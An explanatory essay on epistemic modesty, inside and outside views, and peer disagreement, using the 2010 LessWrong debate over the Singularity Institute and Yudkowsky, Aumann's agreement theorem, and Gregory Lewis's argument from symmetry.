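# Epistemic modesty and object-level argument in work on existential risk

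## What are the two sides arguing about?

Epistemic modesty means considering how reliable people are, including oneself, when deciding what to believe. Philosophers study it as a general problem about disagreement. It is also a practical dispute among people who work on risks to humanity's survival, because they often claim that a small number of researchers, including themselves, may help prevent a catastrophe that most other people ignore.

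Suppose six researchers publish a long argument that a certain kind of laboratory work could start a pandemic no country could contain. They add that their own research may prevent it, and they ask for money. A critic replies that none of them has run a virology laboratory, that their salaries depend on donors who find the argument convincing, and that hardly any of the small groups in history that believed humanity needed them to prevent a disaster turned out to be right. The researchers respond that he has not named a single step in the argument that fails. He answers that he doesn't need to, because if most arguments of this sort from groups of this sort are wrong, this one probably is too.

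The critic's facts are relevant to whether a stranger should trust the group. But none of them is about viruses, and all of them would still be true if the danger were real.

A real exchange of this kind took place in 2010 over the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, writes about AI and human reasoning and has argued against epistemic modesty for many years, at greatest length in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. Robin Hanson, an economist, has long taken the other side. In *Modest Epistemology*, abramdemski and Ravid write that Yudkowsky sees little reason to move one's opinion toward that of an irrational person, while Hanson thinks that even irrational people gain by moving toward each other.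 Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues for an especially strong version of modesty. Lewis was studying biological catastrophes when he wrote it, so the advice applied to his own job.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Lewis begins with an example in which your mother plans to bet against Google's shares tomorrow because she is sure they will crash. You could argue with her about Google, its profits and the price of its stock. This is object-level reasoning, about the problem itself. Or you could point out that hedge funds with better data will be on the other side of her bet, that day traders tend not to make much money, and that the whole family thinks the plan is a bad idea. This is meta-level reasoning, about the reasoner: her credentials, track record and biases, and who agrees or disagrees with her.

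Meta-level reasoning becomes awkward when people apply it to themselves, because someone who doubts her own judgment has to use that same judgment to assess it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Self-Doubt* treats this as a threat of incoherence that does not arise when we doubt someone else's competence. Track records and other people's opinions partly avoid the problem because they come from outside one's own judgment, but one must still judge which records and which people count.

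Much of the argument concerns one kind of meta-level evidence, the outside view, which is a prediction based on the results of similar cases. These cases are called the reference class. The inside view is a judgment based on a model of the case and its details. For example, a homeowner takes the inside view if she estimates when her new kitchen will be ready by adding up the days for plumbing, wiring and tiling. She takes the outside view if she asks ten neighbours how long their kitchens took, learns that eight finished a month late, and expects the same for hers.

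Every case belongs to many classes, which makes the outside view hard to apply. Kitchens in old houses may run later than most, while this builder's kitchens may run earlier. In the pandemic example, the critic chose the class of small groups who thought they would save the world. The researchers would rather be classed with scientists who published a technical warning about a specific hazard, a group that surely has a better record. Choosing between these classes takes some knowledge of the case, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary. The term has also become vague. According to a page on humility at LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, Daniel Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that people were using "outside view" for analogies, extrapolated trends, corrections for bias and trust in the majority. These methods can fail in different ways, so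 an appeal to "the outside view" conveys little until the speaker names the class.

Both sides usually state their beliefs as credences. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person who thinks rain tomorrow is likely but not certain might have a credence of 0.7. Calibration is how closely credences match how often the predicted things happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gave 0.7. One dry day doesn't show that she is poorly calibrated, because judging calibration takes a long run of forecasts with known outcomes. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where rain falls on three days in ten, someone who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

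An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right about a given question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the example of a sister who remembers a different name for the town where your family once spent a holiday, and whose memory has proved about as good as yours. One peer may have more background knowledge and the other more time, so long as the advantages cancel out.

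"As likely to be right" can mean equally likely when two people disagree, or equally likely as judged before hearing the other person's opinion. Danny and Janice, two students in the same entry, illustrate the first meaning. They often get different answers to their mathematics homework, and in those cases each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the remaining 20%. When they next disagree, Danny has no reason to trust his own answer over hers. The second meaning applies to a person who is very confident that the planet is warming and thinks Taylor equally likely to judge the matter correctly. If Taylor turns out to deny it, he will be 95% sure that the mistake is hers, because he takes her opinion itself as evidence that something has gone wrong with her reasoning. The pandemic researchers could say the same about a virologist who dismisses them, and much of the dispute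 between the two sides is about whether they are entitled to.

### Weak modesty, strong modesty and humility

Epistemic modesty comes in degrees. If you believe that the bins go out on Thursday, but every neighbour's bin is at the kerb on Tuesday morning, you have at least some reason to doubt your memory. Lewis regards this weak form of modesty as almost beyond argument. He defends a much stronger form, in which your credence should, in virtually all cases, follow the balance of opinion among your peers and those better placed than you, with your own conviction counting for no more than one peer's. On this view, if Adam gives a credence of 0.8 that a tree is an oak and Beatrice, his peer, gives 0.4, both should settle near 0.6. Where real experts exist, the result is close to deference, which means adopting someone's view because they are reliable, without checking their argument, as most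 patients do with a doctor.

Adam's impression, what he would believe from his own assessment alone, is still 0.8. His all-things-considered view, which also takes into account what Beatrice thinks, is 0.6. The gap can be much wider. Suppose one of the pandemic researchers has an impression of 0.5 that the disaster will happen, and nine people whom she accepts as peers average 0.02. If she gives all ten opinions equal weight, her all-things-considered credence is about 0.07. If she practised only weak modesty, she would also go below 0.5, but weak modesty doesn't specify by how much.

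The two camps agree about humility more than their rhetoric suggests. abramdemski and Ravid define humility as the general expectation that one is fallible. They define modest epistemology as the further claim that, because of this, one should rely heavily on the outside view and move toward average opinion, even when one has strong arguments for one's own. Yudkowsky accepts humility but rejects modest epistemology. His 2006 essay *The Proper Use of Humility*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes an engineer who builds fail-safe mechanisms into a machine she is sure will not fail, and a student who double-checks his answers on a mathematics test. Both are humble in the sense he approves of, since they "take specific actions in anticipation of" their own errors. Another student reasons that no amount of checking could make him certain, so he hands in the test without checking it. Yudkowsky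 thinks most appeals to humility he hears are like this one, an excuse to shrug. He adds that it is easy to admit one could be wrong and then carry on as before.

Lewis would not defend the second student either. When he seems to have found something new outside his own field, he searches the literature and takes the idea to specialists, which is another way of double-checking. He objects to people who are very confident about a subject they understand poorly, and he is not asking anyone to defer to status. Some contributors to LessWrong use "modesty" to mean letting a fear of looking arrogant govern what one thinks, but Lewis says explicitly that this is not his complaint.

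Both sides expect to make mistakes and want to prepare for them. They disagree about how much weight to give other people's opinions once you have examined the argument yourself, and about how much of your working time to spend assessing your own reliability. Lewis suggests that even in messy cases, an hour spent finding out which experts to believe may improve your accuracy more than an hour spent on the relevant physics, while Yudkowsky would mostly study the physics.

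### Believing, acting and speaking

It helps to ask separately what a person should believe, what she should do and what she should say, because modesty may be right for one of these and wrong for another.

People who suspend judgment still have to act. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor named Laksha has to choose between surgery and continued medication for a patient. Her colleagues lean different ways, but all agree that it is a close call. She should suspend judgment about which treatment is better, but she still has to treat the patient. If she spends another week investigating, she has chosen against surgery for that week. Donors and researchers are in the same position. Someone who gives nothing because they decline to form a view about the pandemic argument has acted just as a convinced sceptic would.

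A lower credence also doesn't necessarily lead to a different action. The researcher who lowered her credence from 0.5 to 0.07 may well continue her work, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than that. Whether she should depends on what the work costs, whether it could do harm, and what else she could do with her time. She might also keep her credence at 0.5 and still hesitate to take a drastic step that nine sensible people oppose.

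Beatrice must also decide which of her two numbers to report. Although Lewis defends modesty, he thinks the own impression is usually more useful to make public, because other people want to combine many independent opinions. If Beatrice announces 0.6 after hearing Adam, anyone who averages her figure with his counts part of Adam's opinion twice. Reporting the own impression seems right among colleagues who understand the convention. It is riskier with a newspaper, whose readers will take "0.5" as the researcher's view, all things considered.

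### Why existential risk makes the question harder

In most fields a dispute like this would die down over time, because events would show who had been right. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Similarly, a person can recover from a broken leg, but not from death or a lifetime in prison. By this definition a world war fought with conventional weapons, however terrible, is not an existential risk, because humanity could eventually recover.

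Bostrom's notion of risk is also explicitly subjective. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but he counts it as an existential risk at the time, given what people then knew. He concludes that we must act on the best current estimate, and the dispute over modesty is largely about whose estimate is best.

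Trial and error cannot answer the question, as Bostrom points out, because nobody could learn from the error. Betting does not help either, because anyone who bet on human extinction could never collect. Years without a catastrophe also provide little evidence. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 each year and another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The first would give fifty years without a catastrophe a probability of about 95%, and the second about 99.95%. If those fifty years pass without one, the odds shift in the second researcher's favour by only about 5%, although the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

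Weather forecasters improve because they find out every evening how accurate they were. For existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between questions that resolve soon but are of doubtful relevance and questions that matter most but may take decades to resolve. The lack of feedback can mislead people in either direction. People on flood plains often refuse insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, cites research from 1962 that attributes this to their inability to imagine a flood that has never occurred. But someone who predicts a flood in some unspecified future year can keep predicting it for life without having to admit a mistake.

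Deference is harder too, because there are few people to defer to. *Democratising Risk* describes existential risk studies as a relatively small field, but one that has grown considerably over about ten years. Lewis says so few people have studied global catastrophic biological risks that the subject does not yet have settled methods. He proposes to consult experts in neighbouring fields, and to ask whether a crowd of reasonable people would agree with him if they looked into the matter. The second is a thought experiment, so he has to use his own judgment to answer it.

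Discussion doesn't reliably lead the existing experts to agree, either. For *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) debate such risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much.

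The two sides also draw different conclusions from the size of the stakes. Bostrom notes that if future generations count, the harm from an existential catastrophe grows by a further factor, whose size depends on how much we discount distant benefits. With enough at stake, the difference between a credence of 0.02 and one of 0.07 could decide where a great deal of money and effort should go, which is a reason to examine the argument closely. A critic can reply that the belief that everything depends on one's own work is flattering and useful for raising money, so the people who hold it have more reason than most to wonder how they came to believe it.

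## What happened when a project was told to doubt itself in 2010?

In August 2010 the Singularity Institute was in much the same position as the pandemic researchers. It claimed to be working on a danger that most people ignored, and it needed donations. *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010) is one of a series of LessWrong posts in which the contributor multifoliaterose asked whether donors should support the institute. As he understood it, the institute made two claims. The first was that an organisation with its resources could best reduce existential risk by promoting research on Friendly AI (AI that would stay beneficial to humanity even if it became very powerful), opposing unsafe AI and encouraging rational thought. The second was that no other donation reduced existential risk as cost-effectively as one to the institute. Before judging the second claim, he wanted to explain why self-doubt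 mattered and give the staff a chance to respond.

The immediate cause was a remark under one of his earlier posts. A reader, JRMayne, understood Yudkowsky to be claiming that he was the most important person in human history, and said this made him much less optimistic that the institute would achieve anything. He would not donate even if Yudkowsky stopped saying such things, because Yudkowsky would presumably still think them. Yudkowsky replied without disputing the claim. When multifoliaterose invited him to disown it, he didn't answer, and multifoliaterose took his silence as further confirmation. The silence was weak evidence, since people ignore comments for many reasons and the institute had just held a conference. Another reader, Airedale, then pointed out an essay in which Yudkowsky had publicly doubted his own abilities. In response, multifoliaterose added a note that he found this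 reassuring and was now much less confident that Yudkowsky made the claim.

### The critic's case

multifoliaterose had been wrong about himself in both directions. In high school he believed that God had planned for him to save the human race. He had also spent years giving too much weight to other people's careless opinions, because he assumed that anyone who sounded confident had thought as hard as he had. He therefore agreed with Yudkowsky that people can overdo humility, and that someone who is too attached to the idea of human fallibility may stop trying to improve.

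multifoliaterose first argues that people do what makes them feel good, and thinking highly of themselves feels good, so they fit new facts into a flattering story. Suppose a researcher learns that a rival's method works better than hers. Admitting it would hurt, so she looks for a flaw in the rival's data, and she probably feels quite objective while she does it. multifoliaterose wants to change what she finds rewarding. If she is proud of doubting herself, the admission still hurts, but it also gives her a reason to think well of herself, and refusing to consider the evidence would hurt too. He concludes that people should treat self-doubt as morally valuable in its own right, and he thinks nothing else can protect them from self-serving stories.

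multifoliaterose was arguing against Yudkowsky's essay *Tsuyoku Naritai!* (Japanese for "I want to become stronger"), which advises readers to "take no pride in your confession that you too are biased" and to celebrate only when they have less to confess. One commenter defended Yudkowsky's view by arguing that finding a flaw is useful only if you go on to investigate and fix it, so the fix is what should feel good. Neither side offered much evidence about which kind of pride works better. multifoliaterose relied on his own history and a general account of human evolution. An obvious risk of his proposal is that a person who enjoys confessing faults can confess many of them without correcting any.

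His second argument concerns what anyone can reasonably believe. He wrote that the modern world is so complicated that nobody, however talented, can have good reason to think themselves the most important person in history unless they have already done something that "very visibly and decisively alters the fate of humanity". In his view, anyone who believed this of themselves in 2010 was suffering from delusions of grandeur. Commenting on the same earlier post as JRMayne, a reader called timtyler had said that many people have an inflated view of their own importance, that it helps them get hired, and that it was surely no big deal. multifoliaterose quoted this remark and answered that anything with even a slight systematic negative effect on existential risk was a big deal. He also thought outsiders could reasonably suspect the institute of holding beliefs that Yudkowsky had constructed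 to flatter himself.

The demand for a visible achievement is hard to meet when the work is preventive. Someone who stops a pandemic before it starts may have nothing to show for it. Even a person whose work was decisive might learn this only afterwards, or never. One commenter accepted that a visible and decisive deed would be good evidence of importance, but denied that critics could insist on that kind of evidence in every case.

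### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky treated the principle as an absolute rule and asked what would follow from it. If nobody can ever be justified in believing they are so important, the world must be arranged so that good reasoning never leads anyone to that belief. But whether good reasoning leads to it depends on facts about AI, such as how dangerous it is and how many people are working on it. multifoliaterose had therefore drawn a conclusion about the world from the kinds of thoughts that reminded him of his teenage delusions.

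Yudkowsky then applied the principle to a specific research problem. He thought that the key to Friendly AI was reflective decision theory, which is about how an agent should make decisions when it can modify itself, and that practically nobody was working on it. If he could know both of these things, he would also know that he was one of a handful of people working on a problem that might decide humanity's future, which is very close to the belief that the principle rules out. So if the principle is right, he cannot know that reflective decision theory is critical, and it was a mistake to start working on it. But if a thousand mathematicians joined the field, none of them would be especially important, so they could all believe again that the problem was critical, although nothing in the mathematics had changed. Yudkowsky concluded that a principle with such consequences must be false.

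Similarly, a woman on a beach might see a swimmer in trouble and notice that nobody else is looking. If she accepted a rule that she could never be the most important person on the beach, she would have to conclude that the swimmer was fine, when she ought to decide by looking at the swimmer.

This is why Yudkowsky had a policy of keeping his thoughts on Friendly AI at the object level and "not worrying about how important or unimportant" they made him. He thought he could find out whether reflective decision theory was the key to Friendly AI only by thinking about Friendly AI, and that any other approach would just produce noise in his brain. He agreed it was ridiculous that so few people were working on the problem, but he blamed the world for that. He also thought that anyone who started arguing about his own importance was sure to lose, whatever the truth. He returned to these objections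 in his 2017 book.

The policy makes sense for a researcher choosing between two mathematical problems, because thinking about his own status will not tell him which one matters. But a donor deciding whether to pay that researcher needs to know how likely he is to succeed. One reader told Yudkowsky that he had probably refuted the principle as an absolute but was choosing not to engage with the question of hubris directly.

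### The principle as a reference class

A commenter called khafra proposed reading the principle as a statement about people who think they are among the most important in the world but have not yet done anything visible to change it. Most people in this reference class are wrong, so learning that Yudkowsky belongs to it should make one much more doubtful that he is that important. But the probability is very low rather than zero, so evidence about AI can still raise it. Yudkowsky's objection would succeed if the probability were zero, because no evidence could then raise it.

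Suppose, for illustration, that a member of this class has odds of 1 to 100,000 of being right. You then examine the arguments that AI is dangerous and the signs that hardly anyone is working on it, and judge that you would be 1,000 times more likely to find evidence this good if the claim were true than if it were false. Multiplying the odds by 1,000 gives 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. Someone who ignored the reference class and started from odds of 1 to 100 would end up at 10 to 1 in favour after seeing the same evidence.

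khafra did not claim to know whether the real evidence was strong enough to overcome the low starting point. multifoliaterose said that this was what he had meant all along, and that Yudkowsky had distorted his argument. Another commenter thought that this left little to discuss. If multifoliaterose had only pointed out which class Yudkowsky fell into, the next step was to read what Yudkowsky had written about Friendly AI. That seems right, because the figure of 1,000 can only come from studying the problem. But a reader who studies the problem and forgets the starting odds will also get the wrong answer.

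The starting odds are also hard to estimate. One commenter on *The Importance of Self-Doubt* thought the record of would-be saviours was so bad that nobody should claim more than a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and cited lists of people who had claimed to be the Messiah. Others asked for ten examples who had not relied on the supernatural, and offered counterexamples. One was Francis Bacon, who believed, correctly in their view, that his scientific method would greatly improve human life. Another was Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, but the sceptic replied that Petrov had never claimed that he would save the world.

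The sceptic conceded that a narrower class provides weaker evidence, because it contains fewer failures. A common rule of thumb for such records, due to Laplace, is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The next person's chance of success is then about one in a million after a million failed attempts, and about one in a thousand after a thousand. So if critics and supporters choose different classes, their starting estimates can differ by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the effect of all the evidence in the example above.

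### Which claims does self-doubt affect?

Another commenter complained that the post had mixed up several different issues, and separated them into nine claims about a person X:

1. The world is in danger, and saving it would matter more than most other things people can do.
2. Friendly AI is possible.
3. Friendly AI, if possible, would help to save the world.
4. If Friendly AI is possible, X's work contributes to developing it.
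5. X's work contributes to saving the world.
6. Most people's work does not.
7. X's work is more important than most people's.
8. X believes that X's work is more important than most people's.
9. X suffers from delusions of grandeur.

X is right to believe the eighth claim if X's work really is more important than most people's, although we usually infer delusions of grandeur from such beliefs because they are usually false. Whether the work is that important depends on the first six claims, of which only the fourth, that X's work contributes to Friendly AI, makes an independent assumption about X. Vanity might lead X to overrate this contribution, but it has no bearing on whether Friendly AI is possible or the world is in danger. Even a small part in saving the world would matter more than most jobs, so the contribution need not be large. The commenter thought that Yudkowsky did overrate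 his technical ability, though less than the post suggested, and that the argument still held.

This analysis applies best to someone who can assess the claims about AI independently. A donor who believes Friendly AI is possible mainly because X says so has a further reason to care about X's judgment. If X proves unreliable, the donor also loses most of the evidence for the second and third claims, even though the facts about AI have not changed. The institute's later funders had to deal with this problem.

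multifoliaterose said he agreed with almost everything in the analysis. He thought that people working on Friendly AI could credibly believe their work had a higher expected value than that of 99.99% of the population. In a world of about 7 billion people, that still leaves some 700,000 others whose work might be as valuable. What he would not accept was that Yudkowsky had the highest expected value of anyone who had ever lived, and the nine claims don't support that conclusion, because the seventh compares X only with most people. JRMayne noticed the same gap. He objected to the further beliefs that nobody else could do the work and that no other project was likely to save the world.

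Other commenters questioned the sixth claim. They argued that farmers and chip designers keep a technological society running, and that only such a society could deflect an asteroid. They also argued that anyone who built Friendly AI would have to use many results from people who had never heard of it.

Another commenter passed on to Yudkowsky a different argument from Carl Shulman, who was working with Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on a paper about related questions. Shulman had argued that even if reflective decision theory was as important as Yudkowsky believed, and Yudkowsky were killed in a car accident the next day, other people would probably take up the work as it became more urgent, if it was necessary.

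The importance of a task can therefore be much greater than the difference any one person makes to it. Suppose that solving a problem would reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, that X would certainly solve it, and that there is a 90% chance that others would solve it in time without X. Then X's involvement reduces the risk by one percentage point, which is still an enormous contribution but a tenth of what X might claim. Elsewhere, a commenter compared AI to climate change and resource depletion, where governments and companies do more as a problem gets closer. The same commenter noted that early work provides some insurance in case AI turns out to be easy to build, and that starting early helps because some lines of research take years to develop.

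This is probably the best argument in the exchange against the idea that Yudkowsky was uniquely important. It depends on an object-level question, how institutions respond to approaching dangers, and not on his psychology.

Self-doubt could still affect how well Yudkowsky did the work. The commenter cousin_it thought the criticism was wasted effort, because if Yudkowsky was right about AI he was not deluded about his importance, and if he was wrong the field would merely have one more crank. Another commenter answered that he might be right about the danger and still be too sure of himself to deal with it well. In Tolkien's story, a Frodo who thought he could beat the Nazgûl in hand-to-hand combat would lose the ring, and an arrogant Frodo might drive away the companions he needed.

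### The one-in-a-billion estimate

Late in the discussion, a commenter called Unknowns listed three beliefs that he thought nobody could reasonably hold together with great confidence. The first was "I am critical to this Friendly AI project", where the project had a significant chance of success. The others were that Friendly AI had no significant chance without the project, and that the world was doomed without Friendly AI. Even if the three beliefs were independent and each had a probability of 90%, the probability of all three would be only about 73%. Unknowns thought it would be unreasonable to give the combination more than 5%. Yudkowsky said that his own figure was certainly below 70%. He objected that people were ruling out a conclusion for psychological reasons and then using this to reject premises that they ought to judge separately.

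multifoliaterose then explained that he mainly objected to the first belief, and put the chance that Yudkowsky would succeed in playing a critical role in his Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. This is about the chance of getting thirty heads in a row with a fair coin. One commenter suggested turning it into a bet: Yudkowsky would pay one cent if he made no useful contribution in the next fifty years, and multifoliaterose would pay him $10 million if he did. A useful contribution is much easier to make than a critical one, so the bet was not quite fair, but it gives an idea of how confident the estimate was.

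Yudkowsky asked what multifoliaterose thought he knew about Friendly AI that Yudkowsky did not. multifoliaterose replied that a group as small as the institute was very unlikely to build a general AI within fifty years, that Yudkowsky had no experience of research on narrower AI, and that more academics would be working on general AI if it were easy. He also said he had assumed the institute meant to build the system by itself. These reasons concern Yudkowsky's record and the difficulty of the problem, not delusions of grandeur, so multifoliaterose also needed object-level arguments once he had to defend a number.

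Several people found it ironic that he had accused Yudkowsky of overconfidence and then produced such an extreme figure. One of them made his own rough estimate: a 10% chance that general AI was easy enough for the world to build in the next few decades, a 1% chance that in that case a team of supergeniuses could build the friendly kind first, and a 10% chance that Yudkowsky could assemble such a team. The product is 1 in 10,000.

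He did not need multifoliaterose to accept this estimate. If multifoliaterose was 90% sure that the true figure was one in a billion and gave a 10% chance to its being 1 in 10,000, his overall probability should be about 1 in 100,000 (10% of 1 in 10,000). This is 10,000 times higher than his estimate of one in a billion. To stay below one in a billion, multifoliaterose would have to be more than 99.999% sure that the 1 in 10,000 figure was wrong.

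A defender of the estimate argued that one in a billion is not so strange a number, since three independent obstacles that each leave a 1-in-1,000 chance of success would produce it. But the critic would have to be almost certain that all three obstacles existed and were independent. multifoliaterose was not persuaded by the mixture argument, and said that people could use similar remarks to justify nearly anything. He had a point, because the argument gives a high answer whenever someone proposes an optimistic model and insists that it deserves a 10% chance. But he also admitted that his own figure might be a gross underestimate, and if he took that possibility seriously, he should already have raised the figure.

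One commenter suspected that multifoliaterose had averaged his probabilities in the wrong way. If you think 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 trillion are equally likely to be right, your probability should be their ordinary average, which is about 1 in 20,000. The geometric mean, which is halfway between them if you count zeros, is one in a billion. multifoliaterose said that he had used the ordinary average, but his number looks like the kind people get from a geometric mean.

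A commenter also asked how he could think so little of Yudkowsky's chances when he ranked work on Friendly AI above the work of 99.99% of the population. He accepted another reader's answer that people can do things together that none of them could do alone, such as carrying a couch downstairs. He thought the institute should work with existing institutions and help build a larger research community. Donors could assess that advice without deciding what Yudkowsky thought of himself.

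### The critic's second thoughts

Some readers who agreed with many of the criticisms disliked how personal the post was, and one wished multifoliaterose had sent the personal parts by email. He replied that he had been conflicted about it, but that Yudkowsky didn't seem to be reading his private messages. On 1 October 2010 he published a follow-up called *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure: A Lesson in Communication*.

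In February 2014 he added a note at the top of *The Importance of Self-Doubt*, writing that feedback had convinced him the post carried unnecessary negative connotations, though he had tried to avoid them, and that he would now frame it differently. The institute, by then called MIRI, had changed substantially since 2010, and he no longer thought the criticisms applied to it, though he did not say they had been wrong when he made them.

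## Why give your own view no more weight than a peer's?

At the end of their 2010 exchange, multifoliaterose and Yudkowsky still disagreed about Yudkowsky's chances of success, though each had heard the other's reasons. Most arguments end in disagreement, and few people are embarrassed by it. But two ideally rational people who started from the same assumptions could not still disagree after such an exchange, and the strongest case for modesty begins with the proof of this.

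### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people with the same priors must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge between them. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before learning anything relevant to it, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on.

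Two people who share a prior can't still disagree once their opinions are common knowledge between them, even if they began with very different opinions because they had seen different things. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) explains why with the example of two witnesses, John and Mary, who each glimpse a car speeding away. Suppose that after some discussion it is common knowledge that John thinks the car is X years old and Mary thinks it is Y years old. Consider every possible situation that fits this common knowledge. In some, John had a clear view, and in others he had a poor view but knows a lot about cars. His estimate is X in all of them, so if he forgot everything except that he was in one of these situations, he would still estimate X. By the same reasoning, Mary would still estimate Y. But they would then have the same information, and people with the same prior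 and the same information make the same estimate, so X and Y must be equal.

Aumann's proof assumes very capable reasoners. Lederman points out in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* that it relies on assumptions missing from the statement of the theorem. For example, it must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, and that each updates it by the standard Bayesian rule of ruling out possibilities that conflict with the evidence and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

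Cowen and Hanson think the result is still relevant to real people, because other theorists have relaxed many of its conditions. John and Mary don't need to be certain that they heard each other correctly or that both are honest. If each thinks there is only a small chance of such a problem, their estimates can differ only slightly. They can also have many biases, as long as some part of each person's mind treats that person's first impressions as data to correct, as an honest chief executive would treat reports from unreliable staff.

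The theory also has a consequence that is easy to check. After Mary gives her estimate, she should not be able to predict whether John's next one will be higher or lower than hers, because he should have taken hers into account. Real people can usually predict this. If John says six years and Mary replies three, she can be fairly sure that his next estimate will be more than three.

### Why people go on disagreeing

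People do knowingly disagree, so at least one of the assumptions must be false of them. Cowen and Hanson doubt that people disagree because they are lying, since most of us feel that we believe what we say in an argument. They also doubt that ignorance of the theory explains the disagreement, because academics who have learned it still disagree, even with one another.

Different priors would explain why disagreements persist, and the assumption that people share priors is the one that theorists have not managed to relax. Suppose everyone starts out believing that they reason better than other people. Suppose also that people's opinions depend partly on accidents, such as their mood when they first encountered a subject. Each person will then trust the opinions their own accidents produced over everyone else's, and the disagreements will never end. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94%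 of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague.

Theorists disagree about whether such a prior can be rational, so Cowen and Hanson ask whether it is honest. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people break standards of reasoning they apply to others. Most of us would criticise a school administrator who chose his own son for an award, even if we thought he sincerely believed the boy deserved it. We would object that he believed something convenient without enough reason. Cowen and Hanson tentatively conclude that most disagreements depend on beliefs of this kind, and that self-deception usually prevents people from noticing their own.

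Cowen and Hanson also estimate how many people are free of the problem. If one person in ten thousand is, and each of two billion people has a hundred long conversations with others chosen at random, about a thousand pairs of these exceptional people should have discovered each other and stopped disagreeing, except perhaps about values. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pair, apart from cult-like or fan-like relationships, so they infer that these people must be extremely rare and that their readers have little reason to count themselves among them. The inference is informal, since nobody had searched for such pairs, but it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to be an exception.

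### Agreement is not the same as averaging

Aumann's theorem does not imply that people who disagree should meet in the middle. Lewis gives a counterexample that he takes from Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight, then tells you how the first one landed and tells another person how the second one landed. You both want to know the probability that both are heads, which was 1/4 before either of you learned anything. Your coin is heads, so you announce 1/2. The other person also announces 1/2. He would have announced 0 if his coin had been tails, so it must be heads, and you can now be certain that both are. He can work out the same thing from your announcement. You end up agreeing, as the theorem requires, but on a probability of 1 rather than 1/2, the average of your announcements.

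The theorem describes where ideal reasoners end up, not what to do when you or the other person isn't one. If one of the pandemic researchers and a sceptical virologist still disagree after a long discussion, at least one of them has failed to meet the theorem's conditions. They could reach agreement if either gave way completely, and the proof provides no reason to favour one of these outcomes over the other.

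Cowen and Hanson acknowledge that nobody can agree with everyone, because other people disagree with each other, and that there are many ways to define a middle position. They suggest looking for signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, strong emotion or an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments, and disagreeing only with people who show these signs more strongly than you do. But they warn that self-deceivers would choose whichever signs made their opponents look worse, and they admit to having "no general recipe for how to proceed". Giving a peer's view equal weight therefore needs a further argument.

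### Lewis's argument from symmetry

Lewis gives an argument that doesn't require perfect reasoners. Suppose Adam and Beatrice have discussed at length whether the tree is an oak and have no more evidence to share, but Adam's credence is still 0.8 and Beatrice's is still 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, but he knows their credences and that they are equally reliable. He has no reason to favour either of them, so he settles on 0.6.

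Arithmetic shows why this is sensible. Suppose we measure error as the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't. If it is an oak, Adam's error is 0.04 and Beatrice's is 0.36, which average 0.20, while Oliver's is 0.16. If it isn't, Adam's error is 0.64 and Beatrice's is 0.16, which average 0.40, while Oliver's is 0.36. Either way, Oliver's error is 0.04 lower than the average error from picking Adam or Beatrice at random. He can't beat the better of the two on this tree, but he doesn't know which one that is. Lewis imagines the same argument recurring over ten thousand trees, and in the long run Oliver would beat both.

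Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows, including that they are peers. Adam may be impressed by the shape of the leaves and unable to see why Beatrice isn't. But she is just as puzzled by him, and he has no reason to think she is the one missing something. Lewis concludes that Adam should do what Oliver does.

Adam has looked at the leaves and Oliver hasn't, but Lewis argues that Adam can adopt the average without ignoring what he saw. Adam's credence of 0.8 summarizes everything he noticed, so the leaves have already affected the average. If he moves to 0.6 and then back up to 0.7 because the leaves still look convincing, he counts them twice. That would give his own opinion three times as much weight as his peer's.

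The same reasoning applies to unequal pairs, except that the compromise should be closer to the more reliable person's view. Lewis's extreme example is a layman with a sundial and an expert with an atomic clock. Once they have read the clock, the sundial adds practically no information about the time, so both should go by the clock.

Lewis accepts that simple averaging is not exactly the right rule, both for technical reasons and because of cases like the two coins, but he expects a more precise rule to give nearly the same results. This seems reasonable when both people have seen the same evidence, as with the tree, but less so when each has private information. Two people who have independently found different signs of danger may both have reason to become more worried than either was at first.

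### How much does a crowd help?

The case for modesty grows stronger with the number of peers. If many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, the average usually beats nearly all the individual guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. If the guesses are independent, centred on the true number and have the same typical error (standard deviation), the typical error of their average is one person's typical error divided by the square root of the number of guesses. With 10 people it is about a third of one person's error, and with 100 it is a tenth.

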